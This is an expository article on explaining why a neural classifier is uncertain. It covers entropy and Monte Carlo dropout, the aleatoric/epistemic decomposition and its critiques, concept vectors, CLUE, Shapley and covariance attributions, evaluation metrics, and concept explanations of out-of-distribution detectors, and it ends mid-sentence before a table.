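# Explaining a Classifier's Uncertainty with Concepts

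## What it means to explain uncertainty

A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as a breed for a photograph of a dog or an occupation for a biography. It also outputs a probability for every label, and it is uncertain when those probabilities are spread across several labels. Explaining that uncertainty means finding what causes it in one input or in a whole collection of inputs. Researchers have put far more work into explaining predictions than uncertainty, and most early methods for uncertainty scored individual input features such as pixels. Newer methods explain uncertainty with concepts, which are properties that people can recognise across many inputs, such as a texture, a body part, blur or a kind of wording. Such an explanation is worth having if it is correct and somebody can use it to improve the model,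 but it can be easy to read without meeting either condition.

### Three questions about one photograph

Suppose a classifier has two labels, "wolf" and "Samoyed" (a white, thick-coated breed of dog), and outputs 0.5 for each on some photograph. The prediction is a tie and the classifier is as unsure as it can be, but neither fact helps anyone decide what to do about the photograph. It may be badly blurred, in which case someone should take another. Or it may clearly show a white wolf when the training set held only grey ones, in which case the training set needs more pictures of white wolves. To choose the right remedy, we need to know why the classifier is unsure, and we can't determine that from the probabilities alone.

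In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) ran a picture of a white wolf through a network whose only labels were ten breeds of dog, and the network labelled it a Samoyed. Their explanation of the prediction pointed to a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while their explanation of the uncertainty pointed to a wolf's head, fur and legs. Only the explanation of the uncertainty suggests that the right label was missing from the list. This is a single picture chosen to illustrate the method, so it does not show how often such explanations are right. Phrases like "a wolf's fur" are also human readings of patterns that an algorithm extracted.

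### Measuring how unsure a classifier is

The usual measure is Shannon entropy. For a set of probabilities p(y) over the possible labels y,

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and the unit is the bit. A prediction that puts probability 1 on one label has an entropy of 0 bits. Two equally likely labels give 1 bit, ten equally likely labels about 3.3 bits, and a prediction of 0.9 against 0.1 about 0.47 bits.

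This number can be misleading when it is computed from a single output, because a network may assign a probability near 1 to a label for an input that resembles nothing in its training data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed a remedy now known as Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, which helps to prevent overfitting. Engineers normally disable it after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran the same input through the network many times with different units switched off, and averaged the resulting probabilities. Their theoretical justification was that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, so each pass roughly samples one of the networks that are plausible given the training data. The method works on any network already trained with dropout,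 without changing it.

Gal and Ghahramani trained a small network on handwritten digits, then rotated an image of the digit 1 through twelve positions and ran 100 passes on each. The network predicted 1 for the first five positions, 5 for the next two and 7 for the last five. Where it predicted 5, the scores of the competing digits overlapped heavily from pass to pass, and the probabilities could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so a single pass might have given a confident 5. They advise asking a person to label such an input.

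The number of passes needed depends on the application. Gal and Ghahramani got a reasonable estimate from ten passes in a regression task. A recent medical application, *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, compared settings from 10 to 200 passes and chose 100.

### Dividing the uncertainty in two

With several passes in hand one can also ask whether each pass is unsure by itself or whether the passes disagree. Write p₁, …, p_N for the probabilities from N passes and p̄ for their average. Then

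total uncertainty = H(p̄)

aleatoric uncertainty = (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ)

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric.

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual passes. It is meant to capture noise or ambiguity in the data, which more data would not remove. The epistemic part grows as the passes disagree more, and it is meant to capture what the model has not learned but could learn from more data. It equals the mutual information between the label and the network's parameters, which is how much one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which of the plausible networks is the right one. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces the identity behind this split to a 1965 textbook by Ash and credits Depeweg and colleagues (2018) with formalising it for machine learning.

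Two passes and two labels are enough to see it work. All entropies below are in bits.

| Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

A user who saw only the averaged output could not tell the first three rows apart. When both passes return (0.5, 0.5), both outputs indicate that the photograph is ambiguous, as might happen if it were too blurry to classify. When one returns (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), each prediction is fairly confident but they contradict each other, which is the pattern one would hope to see for the white wolf.

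Researchers dispute whether the two parts really measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics but object to the interpretation. Suppose a model treats every probability of "wolf" from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Its epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum, but the formula gives about 0.28 bits and attributes the other 0.72 to the data. The formula gives its maximum of 1 bit when the model has narrowed the possibilities to two equally plausible ones, "certainly wolf" and "certainly Samoyed", which arguably reflects much more knowledge. They also object that the aleatoric figure is an average over the probabilities the model considers plausible, so whenever the model has something left to learn, its estimate of the noise in the data is off by an unknown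 amount.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves that a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the true average ambiguity over a group of inputs if the model meets a demanding form of calibration, in which the spread of label probabilities it predicts for the group matches the real spread within the group. Without some such guarantee, uncertainty estimates have done poorly in practice. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty fall to near-random performance once the data contain a non-trivial amount of real ambiguity.

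*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small number of passes also rules out certain combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the average is (0.75, 0.25), a total of 0.81 bits. Four passes can produce this average with no aleatoric uncertainty if three give "wolf" a probability of 1 and one gives "Samoyed" a probability of 1. With two passes, aleatoric uncertainty is lowest when one is at (1, 0) and the other at (0.5, 0.5), so at least 0.5 bits must be aleatoric and at most 0.31 epistemic, regardless of what the network has learned. The paper proves the shape of this limit for two labels and supports it with simulations for more. The limit applies only where aleatoric uncertainty is below 1/N bits, where N is the number of passes, so with 100 passes it hardly matters except for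 very confident predictions.

Large networks, though, tend to make very confident predictions. In Christensen and colleagues' experiments on small images, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest networks. The aleatoric figure was often better at identifying images of classes absent from training, although one would have expected the epistemic figure to be better at this. Christensen and colleagues regard the limit as one of several causes of the shrinking share.

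A method that explains "epistemic uncertainty" explains the number that the formula returns. The explanation can be entirely faithful to that number and still be wrong about what the model failed to learn.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a classifier is uncertain about a particular picture of an animal with fur. A global explanation describes a pattern across a dataset or a model, for example that fur often appears in the pictures the classifier is uncertain about. Collecting local explanations does not automatically produce a global one. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, point out that a map of important pixels applies to only one picture, so a person has to go through the pictures one by one to draw any conclusion about a class, and that the explanations of two pictures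 in the same class may contradict each other.

Concepts make it easier to move from local to global explanations, because the same concept can be scored in every image, whereas the top-left pixel shows something different in each one. Roberts and colleagues average the local scores over all inputs in the uncertain group. This loses information, because a concept that matters greatly in a tenth of the images and not at all in the rest can get the same global score as one that matters slightly in all of them, even though the two would need different repairs.

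### Concepts as directions inside a network

To score a concept, a method first has to locate it in the network. Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) for this purpose in 2017, and much of the later work builds on it. Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a long list of numbers, the layer's activations, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. To find the CAV for "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things (Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 pictures for a concept) and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side.

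Next comes the question of whether the concept matters to a prediction. Let a be the activations for one input, v the CAV scaled to length 1, and h(a) the network's raw score for a class such as "zebra", before the scores become probabilities. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the directional derivative

S = ∇h(a) · v,

the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move a little in the striped direction. This is a local quantity. The authors' method, Testing with CAVs (TCAV), makes it global by counting: the TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Since any set of pictures yields some vector, even a random one, they repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. The precaution is necessary because, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*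 (2025) shows, different random pictures give different vectors for the same concept. Some later authors, Roberts and colleagues among them, also use the name CAV for directions that an algorithm extracts without any labelled examples.

Nothing in the recipe requires h to be a class score. Put the entropy of the network's output in its place, and the derivative along v gives the rate at which uncertainty rises or falls as the activations move towards the concept. With two labels the result is simple. Let p be the probability of "Samoyed", and let s be the rate at which the move raises the Samoyed score relative to the wolf score. The entropy then changes at the rate

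s · p(1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/p).

For example, the concept "fluffy white coat" favours Samoyed. With s = 1, the rate is −0.285 bits for a photograph at p = 0.9 and +0.285 bits for one at p = 0.1. The same concept reduces uncertainty in the first prediction and increases it in the second, so it makes little sense to call a concept "uncertain" without specifying the inputs.

At p = 0.5, where entropy peaks, the logarithm is zero, and so is the derivative for every concept. The measure therefore gives no explanation for the photograph that most needs one. If the average over several dropout passes is a tie, the total uncertainty still has a slope of zero, although its aleatoric and epistemic parts may have slopes that cancel. One way around the problem is to take a step of some size instead of a derivative, as *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) does when it measures how concepts affect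 class predictions. A step that raises the Samoyed score by 1 relative to the wolf score moves p from 0.5 to 0.73 and lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.84, but a step the other way lowers it by the same amount. At a tie, the step therefore shows how strongly the concept affects the choice between the labels, but not whether the concept's presence caused the tie.

No published method appears to explain uncertainty by differentiating entropy along a CAV. The closest is probably *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), which trains its concept directions partly by altering an image's internal representation until the concept detectors are uncertain, and then requiring the network's prediction to be highly uncertain too. However, it uses uncertainty to discover concepts that influence predictions, not to explain the uncertainty itself. Roberts and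 colleagues do explain uncertainty, but by varying the amount of each concept and recording how much the uncertainty varies. They seem to have a similar problem. In one experiment, their importance scores did worse than a plain measure of how strongly each concept was present, and they suspect that altering a concept barely changes the uncertainty measure when the input is already very uncertain.

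### Uncertain explanations are a different subject

A neighbouring literature has nearly the same name but the opposite aim, which is to assess how far one should trust an explanation, usually of an ordinary prediction. *α-TCAV* (2026), for instance, extends Kim and colleagues' method. With one choice of its parameter, the extended method outputs the probability that a class's sensitivity to a concept is really positive. *VOICE* (2024) estimates the uncertainty of an explanation from the variance of contrastive explanations, which explain why a classifier chose one label rather than another.

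The results of the two kinds of work are easy to confuse, but neither can replace the other. A network may be certain that a picture shows a zebra even when the evidence that stripes affected the prediction is weak. In the wolf photograph, the prediction is uncertain, and the explanation that the fur makes it uncertain may or may not be well supported. That explanation can be given error bars too, but the prediction's high entropy does not provide them.

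## Attributing uncertainty to input features, and where this falls short

An uncertainty attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributes to the uncertainty of one prediction. In a table the features are columns, such as age or income, and in an image they are usually pixels. The simplest way to get a score is to change one feature very slightly and measure how fast the entropy changes. Depeweg and colleagues proposed this method, called sensitivity analysis, in 2017, but it works badly on images. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) tried it on MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They took a digit the classifier was unsure of and changed its pixels slightly in the direction that reduced the entropy fastest. The entropy fell, but the new picture looked like the old one with noise added, which didn't show what had been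 wrong with the digit. Some of the changes affected pixels that are black in every picture in the collection.

### Finding a nearby input the classifier is sure about

Antorán and colleagues' own method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), looks for the smallest realistic change that would make the classifier sure. To keep the change realistic it uses a second network, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress each input into a short code and to rebuild the input from that code. A digit of 784 pixels becomes a code z of 20 numbers. The search moves through codes instead of pixels, so whatever it finds should still look like a digit. It starts from the code of the uncertain input x₀, decodes z into an input x, and adjusts z step by step to reduce

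L(z) = H(x) + λ Σ |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|,

where H(x) is the entropy of the classifier's prediction for x and the second term is a penalty for departing from the original. After at most 35 steps, the difference between x and x₀ is the explanation. For one ambiguous digit, CLUE redrew the lower part and left the rest roughly as it was.

A change that lowers the entropy might only exploit a quirk of the classifier. To check for this, Antorán and colleagues needed data whose true ambiguity they could compute. They trained a generative model on a real dataset, then trained the classifier on artificial data drawn from that model. They could then use the generative model to compute whether CLUE's altered inputs were less ambiguous. Their score rewarded methods for removing more uncertainty with smaller changes to the input, with 0 as the best score and 1 as the worst. For aleatoric uncertainty on MNIST, CLUE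 scored 0.27, a method that masks features scored 0.50, and a one-input version of sensitivity analysis scored 0.68. On law-school data with only four features, masking did better than CLUE (0.51 against 0.64). The search through codes seems to help mainly when there are many features.

A user study also tested CLUE with machine-learning graduate students. Each question showed one case the model was uncertain about and a similar case it was certain about, and the student had to predict whether the model would be certain about a third. The four versions of the survey differed in how the certain case was chosen. Ten students took each version and answered 18 questions on law-school and criminal-reoffending data. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE generated the certain case, 62% when other people chose it, 62% when it was random, and 53% when it came from sensitivity analysis, which therefore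 did worse than a random choice. This is good evidence that CLUE taught people something true about the model, although the main study used tables with at most seven named columns.

The first of CLUE's two weaknesses is that one input can have several explanations. In the reoffending data, the model was uncertain about a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one prior conviction. It became certain if the charge was a misdemeanour and she had no prior conviction, but also if she was a man between 25 and 45 with the same charge and prior conviction. Neither change identifies a single cause of the uncertainty, but a user who sees only one of them will probably think it does.

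CLUE's other weakness is its autoencoder. When Antorán and colleagues used one with too little capacity, compressing and rebuilding an uncertain digit was enough to lower the prediction's entropy considerably. The explanation then highlighted whatever the autoencoder could not reproduce, which had little to do with the classifier. An input unlike the training data causes a related problem, because CLUE returns its nearest familiar equivalent. Given the white wolf and an autoencoder trained on dogs, CLUE would presumably return a dog, and the user would have to work out that the right label was missing.

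### Dividing the uncertainty among the features

CLUE produces an altered input, whereas other methods divide the uncertainty among the input features. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. Each player's share is the average change in the result when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the features and the result is the entropy of the prediction.

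In an invented case with two features, the coat and the ears, the entropy is 1 bit when the classifier has neither feature, 1 bit with the coat alone, 0.2 bits with the ears alone and 0.9 bits with both. The coat changes nothing if it is added first and adds 0.7 bits if it is added second, so its share is the average, +0.35 bits. The ears remove 0.8 bits if they are added first and 0.1 bits if they are added second, so their share is −0.45 bits. The ears point clearly to one label, and the coat makes the classifier less certain. The shares sum to −0.1 bits, which is the change in entropy from 1 bit to 0.9.

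The computation needed for the exact result doubles with every added feature. Eleven features have 2,048 possible subsets, and 784 pixels have far too many to enumerate, so images require an approximation. Watson and colleagues propose efficient algorithms and statistical procedures with guaranteed error rates. Their intended uses include detecting when new data differ from the training data and choosing which examples to label or which further measurements to take on a case.

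Gradients take much less computation, since one backward pass through the network scores every pixel. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) reports that uncertainty estimates are often so small that their gradients nearly vanish during the backward pass. At an exact tie, the gradient of the total entropy is zero in any case, for pixels just as for concepts. The paper therefore uses a special backward path from the uncertainty to the probabilities, then to the raw scores, and then through the network to the pixels. It requires the pixel scores to be positive and to account for all of the uncertainty, on the grounds that the uncertainty comes from imperfections in the data.

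Under that last requirement, the ears could never receive −0.45. A gradient map and a Shapley calculation define a contribution differently, so they may give different results for the same photograph without either being wrong. Anyone comparing the two would first have to decide whether a feature can *reduce* uncertainty.

### Comparing the explanations of several networks

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, start from a different measure of uncertainty, the variance of the predictions of several networks. The networks can be an ensemble, meaning several networks trained separately, or the passes of Monte Carlo dropout. The method has three steps:

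1. Run the M networks on the input and record their outputs y₁, …, y_M. For a classifier, these can be the probabilities of one label.
2. Explain each output with an ordinary method for explaining predictions. This gives feature i a score Rᵢₘ in network m, and the scores in a network should add up to its output.
3. For every pair of features, compute the covariance of their scores across the networks:

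Cᵢⱼ = (1/M) Σₘ (Rᵢₘ − R̄ᵢ)(Rⱼₘ − R̄ⱼ),

where R̄ᵢ is the average score of feature i.

For the second step they mostly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the output back through the network, layer by layer, to the input features. These shares are the features' scores. They add up to the output, so the entries of C add up to exactly the variance of the predictions. A diagonal entry, Cᵢᵢ, is the variance that feature i produces by itself. An off-diagonal entry is the joint contribution of two features, which is positive if their scores tend to be high in the same networks and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low.

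A heat map requires one number per feature, and Bley and colleagues offer two ways to get it. The first keeps only the diagonal of C, and the second sums each row, which splits each interaction equally between its two features. Three small cases with two networks and two features show that the choice matters a great deal.

| Scores in network 1 | Scores in network 2 | Predictions | Variance | Diagonal | Row sums |
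|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (3, 1) | 4 and 4 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 2 and 6 | 4 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| (1, 2) | (3, 2) | 3 and 5 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

With scores of (1, 3) and (3, 1), the networks make the same prediction for different reasons. The variance is therefore 0, but the diagonal still gives each feature a score of 1. It gives the same scores when the predictions are 2 and 6. The diagonal measures how much the networks' explanations differ, which is the uncertainty of an *explanation*. Explaining the prediction's uncertainty also requires the interactions, which contribute −2 in the first case and +2 in the second.

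Even so, the diagonal did better than the row sums in Bley and colleagues' main test, feature flipping. The test replaces features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and measures the area under the curve of the variance as it falls, so lower is better. Averaged over seven regression datasets, with ensembles of ten networks, the area was 0.269 for the diagonal, 0.284 for the row sums, 0.288 for LRP applied directly to the variance, and 0.482 for sensitivity analysis. The order was the same with Monte Carlo dropout. Bley and colleagues suggest that an interaction holds only near the original input and becomes unreliable once the test has replaced a few features. But they ran the test on the 100 most uncertain examples from each dataset, so it was unlikely to reveal the diagonal's worst fault, which appears when the networks agree.

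Interactions between features helped explain uncertainty in a study of German electricity prices. Bley and colleagues examined three days in February 2020, when a storm produced a great deal of wind power and an ensemble's price forecasts were very uncertain. The strongest interactions around midnight were between high renewable production and low demand. The diagonal could have shown only that each quantity mattered separately. The interactions led them to suspect that the uncertainty depended on demand minus renewable production, known as residual demand. They checked the whole month and found that uncertainty was higher when residual demand was lower.

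The method cannot explain ambiguity on which the networks agree. If every dropout pass returns (0.5, 0.5) for a blurred photograph, the variance is 0 and there is nothing to attribute, whereas passes of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give a variance of 0.16. The method therefore explains disagreement, which is closer to epistemic than to aleatoric uncertainty. It also cannot attribute uncertainty to a missing feature, because LRP always gives a score of zero to a feature whose value is zero. Bley and colleagues had to re-encode the electricity data for this reason. If black pixels have the value 0 and a digit is ambiguous because part of a stroke is missing, the gap gets a score of zero, but CLUE can draw the stroke in.

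### What happened when the scores were tested

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, evaluated the covariance method with eight metrics, using only the diagonal. They tested it on MNIST and on Wine Quality, in which a network predicts a wine's rating from 11 measurements. They split each dataset into training and test data in five ways and explained 100 test samples from each split.

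For the individual explanations, Schiller and colleagues compared LRP, integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one) and input × gradient. On the wine data they added SHAP, here a sampling estimate of Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for random variations of the input. Both use random sampling, so their scores vary even when the network does not, which violates an assumption of the covariance method. Schiller and colleagues included them to see whether the metrics would detect this problem. The poor results of SHAP and LIME therefore don't count against the method of Watson and colleagues, who apply Shapley values directly to the entropy.

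Five of the metrics cover general qualities. Feature flipping is the test Bley and colleagues used. Repeatability compares the scores from runs with different random seeds, once by the direction of the list of scores (cosine similarity) and once by the order of the features (rank correlation). Input stability is the largest relative change in the scores when the input changes slightly. Complexity is the entropy of the scores, which is low when a few features account for most of the total score.

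The remaining three concern what Schiller and colleagues call conveyance, which is whether uncertainty entering at a feature shows up in its score. For rank improvement, they gave one feature an abnormal value and checked whether it rose in the ranking. For conveyance similarity, they approximated mathematically the scores that dropout should produce, and compared these with the actual scores by direction and by order. With Monte Carlo dropout, the wine data gave these results:

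| Metric | Better | LRP | Integrated gradients | Input × gradient | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | lower | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Repeatability, direction | higher | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability, order | higher | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Input stability | lower | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Complexity | lower | 1.722 | 1.704 | 1.695 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
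| Rank improvement | higher | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Conveyance similarity, direction | higher | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.711 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
| Conveyance similarity, order | higher | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

With SHAP, a second run ranked the features in an order practically unrelated to the first, yet the repeatability of direction was 0.964. This is probably because the scores were nearly equal: SHAP's complexity was 2.378, and the maximum for 11 features, reached when all scores are equal, is 2.398. Two lists of nearly equal scores point in almost the same direction, even if they rank the features differently. Most of what the diagonal picked up was probably sampling noise, spread evenly over the features. SHAP also had the best result for input stability, so that metric did not reveal the fault, and feature flipping barely did.

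On MNIST, Schiller and colleagues replaced SHAP and LIME with a gradient-based variant of SHAP, because purely perturbation-based methods would have taken too long. Every method ranked the pixels in a perfectly repeatable order, but all of them did poorly on the rank-improvement test. For this test, the researchers inverted the colours of 25 random patches in each image, which should have raised the patches' uncertainty scores. The average change in rank was instead negative under every method, from −0.144 to −0.440.

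The formula divides the change in rank by the old rank, so a feature that climbs from tenth place to first scores 0.9, while one that drops from first to tenth scores −9. A few large drops can therefore outweigh many gains. On 11 features, a random ranking would average about −0.65, so SHAP's −0.498 on the wine data is close to chance. Nothing in the MNIST figures suggests that the attributions found the altered patches. Schiller and colleagues leave open whether the attributions or the metric caused the poor results, and note that on MNIST the metric's ranking of the methods was barely consistent from one image to the next.

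Rank improvement and conveyance similarity are both supposed to measure conveyance, but they hardly correlated. On the wine data, the correlations lay between −0.11 and 0.09. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the two metrics capture different aspects of conveyance. They may be right, but the correlations would also be near zero if one of the metrics measured mostly noise. Conveyance similarity compares the scores with an approximation of themselves, so a high value shows that the calculation behaves as the mathematics predicts but does not establish whether the highlighted feature caused the uncertainty.

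Feature flipping comes closest to testing that, and it is not very reliable either. Replacing a feature can push the input away from the training data and create new uncertainty. The test ranked the methods consistently from sample to sample on the wine data (a correlation of 0.845), which gives some support to Bley and colleagues' comparisons, since they also used tabular data. On MNIST the correlation was 0.261. The scores also depended more on the source of the variance than on the explanation method. With dropout, all four methods scored between 0.745 and 0.749 on MNIST, and with dropconnect, which switches off connections instead of units, they scored between 0.490 and 0.512. Schiller and colleagues applied dropconnect only to the last layer and dropout to all the fully connected layers, so this is not a clean comparison of the two.

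### Where the uncertainty is, and what it is

A common criticism of attributions is that they show where the uncertainty is but not what it consists of, and this is fair for heat maps of images. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty by how badly a decoder rebuilds the input from the classifier's internal representation, weighting each feature's error by that feature's importance to the prediction. The weighted errors add up to the total uncertainty, so each one is a feature's share of it. For an immature white blood cell that the classifier got wrong, their map highlighted the nucleus. Wang and colleagues explain that the nucleus has an indented shape, which is unusual in the mature type of cell. The map itself shows only the location, and it might have looked much the same if the problem had been the staining.

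Attributions are easier to interpret in tabular data, where every feature has a name, but they may still not explain why a feature makes the model uncertain. Wang and colleagues' lung-cancer model wrongly gave a 71-year-old man a positive result, with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the feature "Smoker". An oncologist remarked that a yes or no was not enough and that one must know how much the man smokes. This diagnosis is useful and suggests a clear remedy, which is to ask patients how much they smoke, but it came from the oncologist rather than the attribution. The same score could equally have meant that the training data included too few smokers of his age, in which case the remedy would be to add more of these patients.

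The complaint mostly does not apply to CLUE, because its output is a picture of the altered input. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) extends CLUE to search for several distinct alterations at once. For one digit, the results included a clear 7 and a clear 9, so a user can see that the classifier was uncertain between the two. Concept methods instead link the highlighted region to a pattern that recurs in other images.

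Showing people where a classifier's uncertainty lies can help or mislead them. Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts nine blood-cell predictions, first with an uncertainty score and then with an uncertainty map. With the score alone, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 answers. The maps tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones that had a high uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong and the score was low, the effect was mixed, and in four answers the map increased confidence in the error. In all four cases, the experts said the map matched their own sources of uncertainty. They seem to have trusted the prediction because the explanation of its uncertainty was sensible. Five participants are too few to estimate how often this happens.

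### From one input to many

Another complaint is that attributions are only local. As a general claim this is wrong, since the oldest of the methods was global from the start. Depeweg and colleagues did not stop at one input but averaged the size of the derivative over the whole test set:

Iᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ |∂H(xₙ)/∂xₙᵢ|,

where N is the number of test inputs. In a table this gives a ranking of the columns by their influence on the uncertainty. On MNIST, Antorán and colleagues found that the averaged map looked like white noise. Since a given pixel shows something different in each image, the complaint stands for images in a narrower form: one can average the maps, but the average has no clear meaning.

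GLAM-CLUE, a global version of CLUE by Ley and colleagues, avoids averaging pixels. The user first defines groups, such as the digits of one class that the classifier is uncertain about and those that it is certain about. The algorithm then learns a single vector θ that, when added to the code of *any* input in the uncertain group, should produce something close to a member of the certain group. Training keeps θ small and minimises the average distance between each altered input and its nearest certain neighbour. A new input then needs one addition instead of a new search, which Ley and colleagues report is considerably faster.

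A single direction that applies to a whole group is already close to a concept vector, but θ is a direction in the autoencoder's latent space. The classifier determines which inputs count as certain, but the training objective doesn't include its entropy. If the uncertain digits happened to have thinner strokes as well as badly closed loops, θ would thicken the strokes and close the loops, even if thickness made no difference to the classifier. Ley and colleagues got better results when the certain inputs used for training were generated by CLUE, which does use the entropy. In either case θ is unlabeled, so someone has to look at decoded examples to decide what it does.

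### Retraining on the missing images

An attribution would be useful if it helped developers decide which data to collect. Bley and colleagues tested this idea on CelebA, a dataset of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with a classifier that labels faces as male or female. They trained an ensemble of five networks without any pictures of people in eyeglasses, then fine-tuned a copy of the ensemble on the pictures they had left out. They did the same with hats.

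| Missing from training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Hats | 98.0% | 98.3% |

To see whether the attributions would have revealed the gap, Bley and colleagues computed the diagonal scores for 100 test images with the missing feature. All the test images come with labelled outlines of the parts of each face, so they could add up the scores inside the glasses, the hat, the hair and so on, and average the totals over the 100 images. Glasses and hats were a main source of the uncertainty, and their contribution fell sharply after fine-tuning. This is also a global explanation in words people understand, made from ordinary pixel scores. But it requires parts labelled in advance, which are rarely available, and it cannot reveal a cause that has no outline, such as blur.

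The experiment shows that the attributions can confirm a known gap. Bley and colleagues did not use them to choose the data for retraining, because they had removed the glasses and hats themselves and knew what to put back. They also picked the 100 images whose uncertainty fell most after fine-tuning, which guaranteed a fall, so only its location counts as evidence. Restoring the pictures raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, or about 90 more correct answers on 30,000 test images. Bley and colleagues did not compare this gain with the gain from adding an equal number of other new pictures, so we can't tell how much of it came from filling the gap and how much from additional training.

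## Extracting concepts from uncertain and certain inputs

Bley and colleagues could trace uncertainty to eyeglasses only because someone had already outlined the glasses in every test image. Concept extraction does not need such labels. An algorithm searches a network's activations for patterns that recur across many inputs, and a person names each pattern after looking at examples of it. Explaining uncertainty this way requires choosing which inputs to search and measuring how strongly each extracted concept relates to the uncertainty. Roberts and colleagues combined these steps in 2025. Other researchers had already used learned concepts for the closely related problem of explaining why a detector stops a classifier from answering.

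### Explaining why a detector rejects an input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input to a classifier and rejects those that score below a threshold as unlike the training data. One of the simplest detectors, maximum softmax probability (MSP), uses the probability of the classifier's top label as the score, so in effect it rejects inputs the classifier is unsure about. In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) presented what they believed was the first method for explaining a detector's decisions in terms people can understand.

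They cut the classifier in two at one layer. For each input they reduce the layer's activations to scores on a much smaller number of concept vectors, rebuild the activations from those scores with a small extra network, and pass the result through the rest of the classifier. If the detector works as well as before, the concept scores must contain the information it needs. Choi and colleagues measure this with *detection completeness*:

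completeness = (AUROC with rebuilt activations − 0.5) / (AUROC with original activations − 0.5).

The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random familiar input a higher score than a random OOD input, so random guessing gives 0.5. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on the original activations and 0.82 on the rebuilt ones, completeness is (0.82 − 0.5)/(0.90 − 0.5) = 0.8. This definition extends a 2020 measure by Yeh and colleagues, which uses the classifier's accuracy instead of the detector's AUROC.

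Complete concepts can still make a poor explanation if accepted and rejected inputs have similar scores on them. Choi and colleagues therefore add a second criterion, *concept separability*:

J = tr(S_w⁻¹ S_b),

where S_b describes how far apart the average scores of the accepted and rejected inputs lie, and S_w how widely the scores scatter within each group. With one concept, J is the squared difference between the two averages divided by the sum of squared deviations from them. If two accepted inputs score 4 and 6 and two rejected inputs score 1 and 3, the averages are 5 and 2 and J = 9/4 = 2.25. If the rejected inputs also scored 4 and 6, J would be 0, and nobody could tell from this concept why the detector had rejected them.

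Choi and colleagues train the concept vectors and the rebuilding network together, so that the classifier stays accurate, the detector's scores stay close to the originals, and separability is high. The training needs examples of OOD inputs. For a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, they used a general collection of photographs for training and other collections for testing. With photographs of places as the OOD test images, five detectors gave these results:

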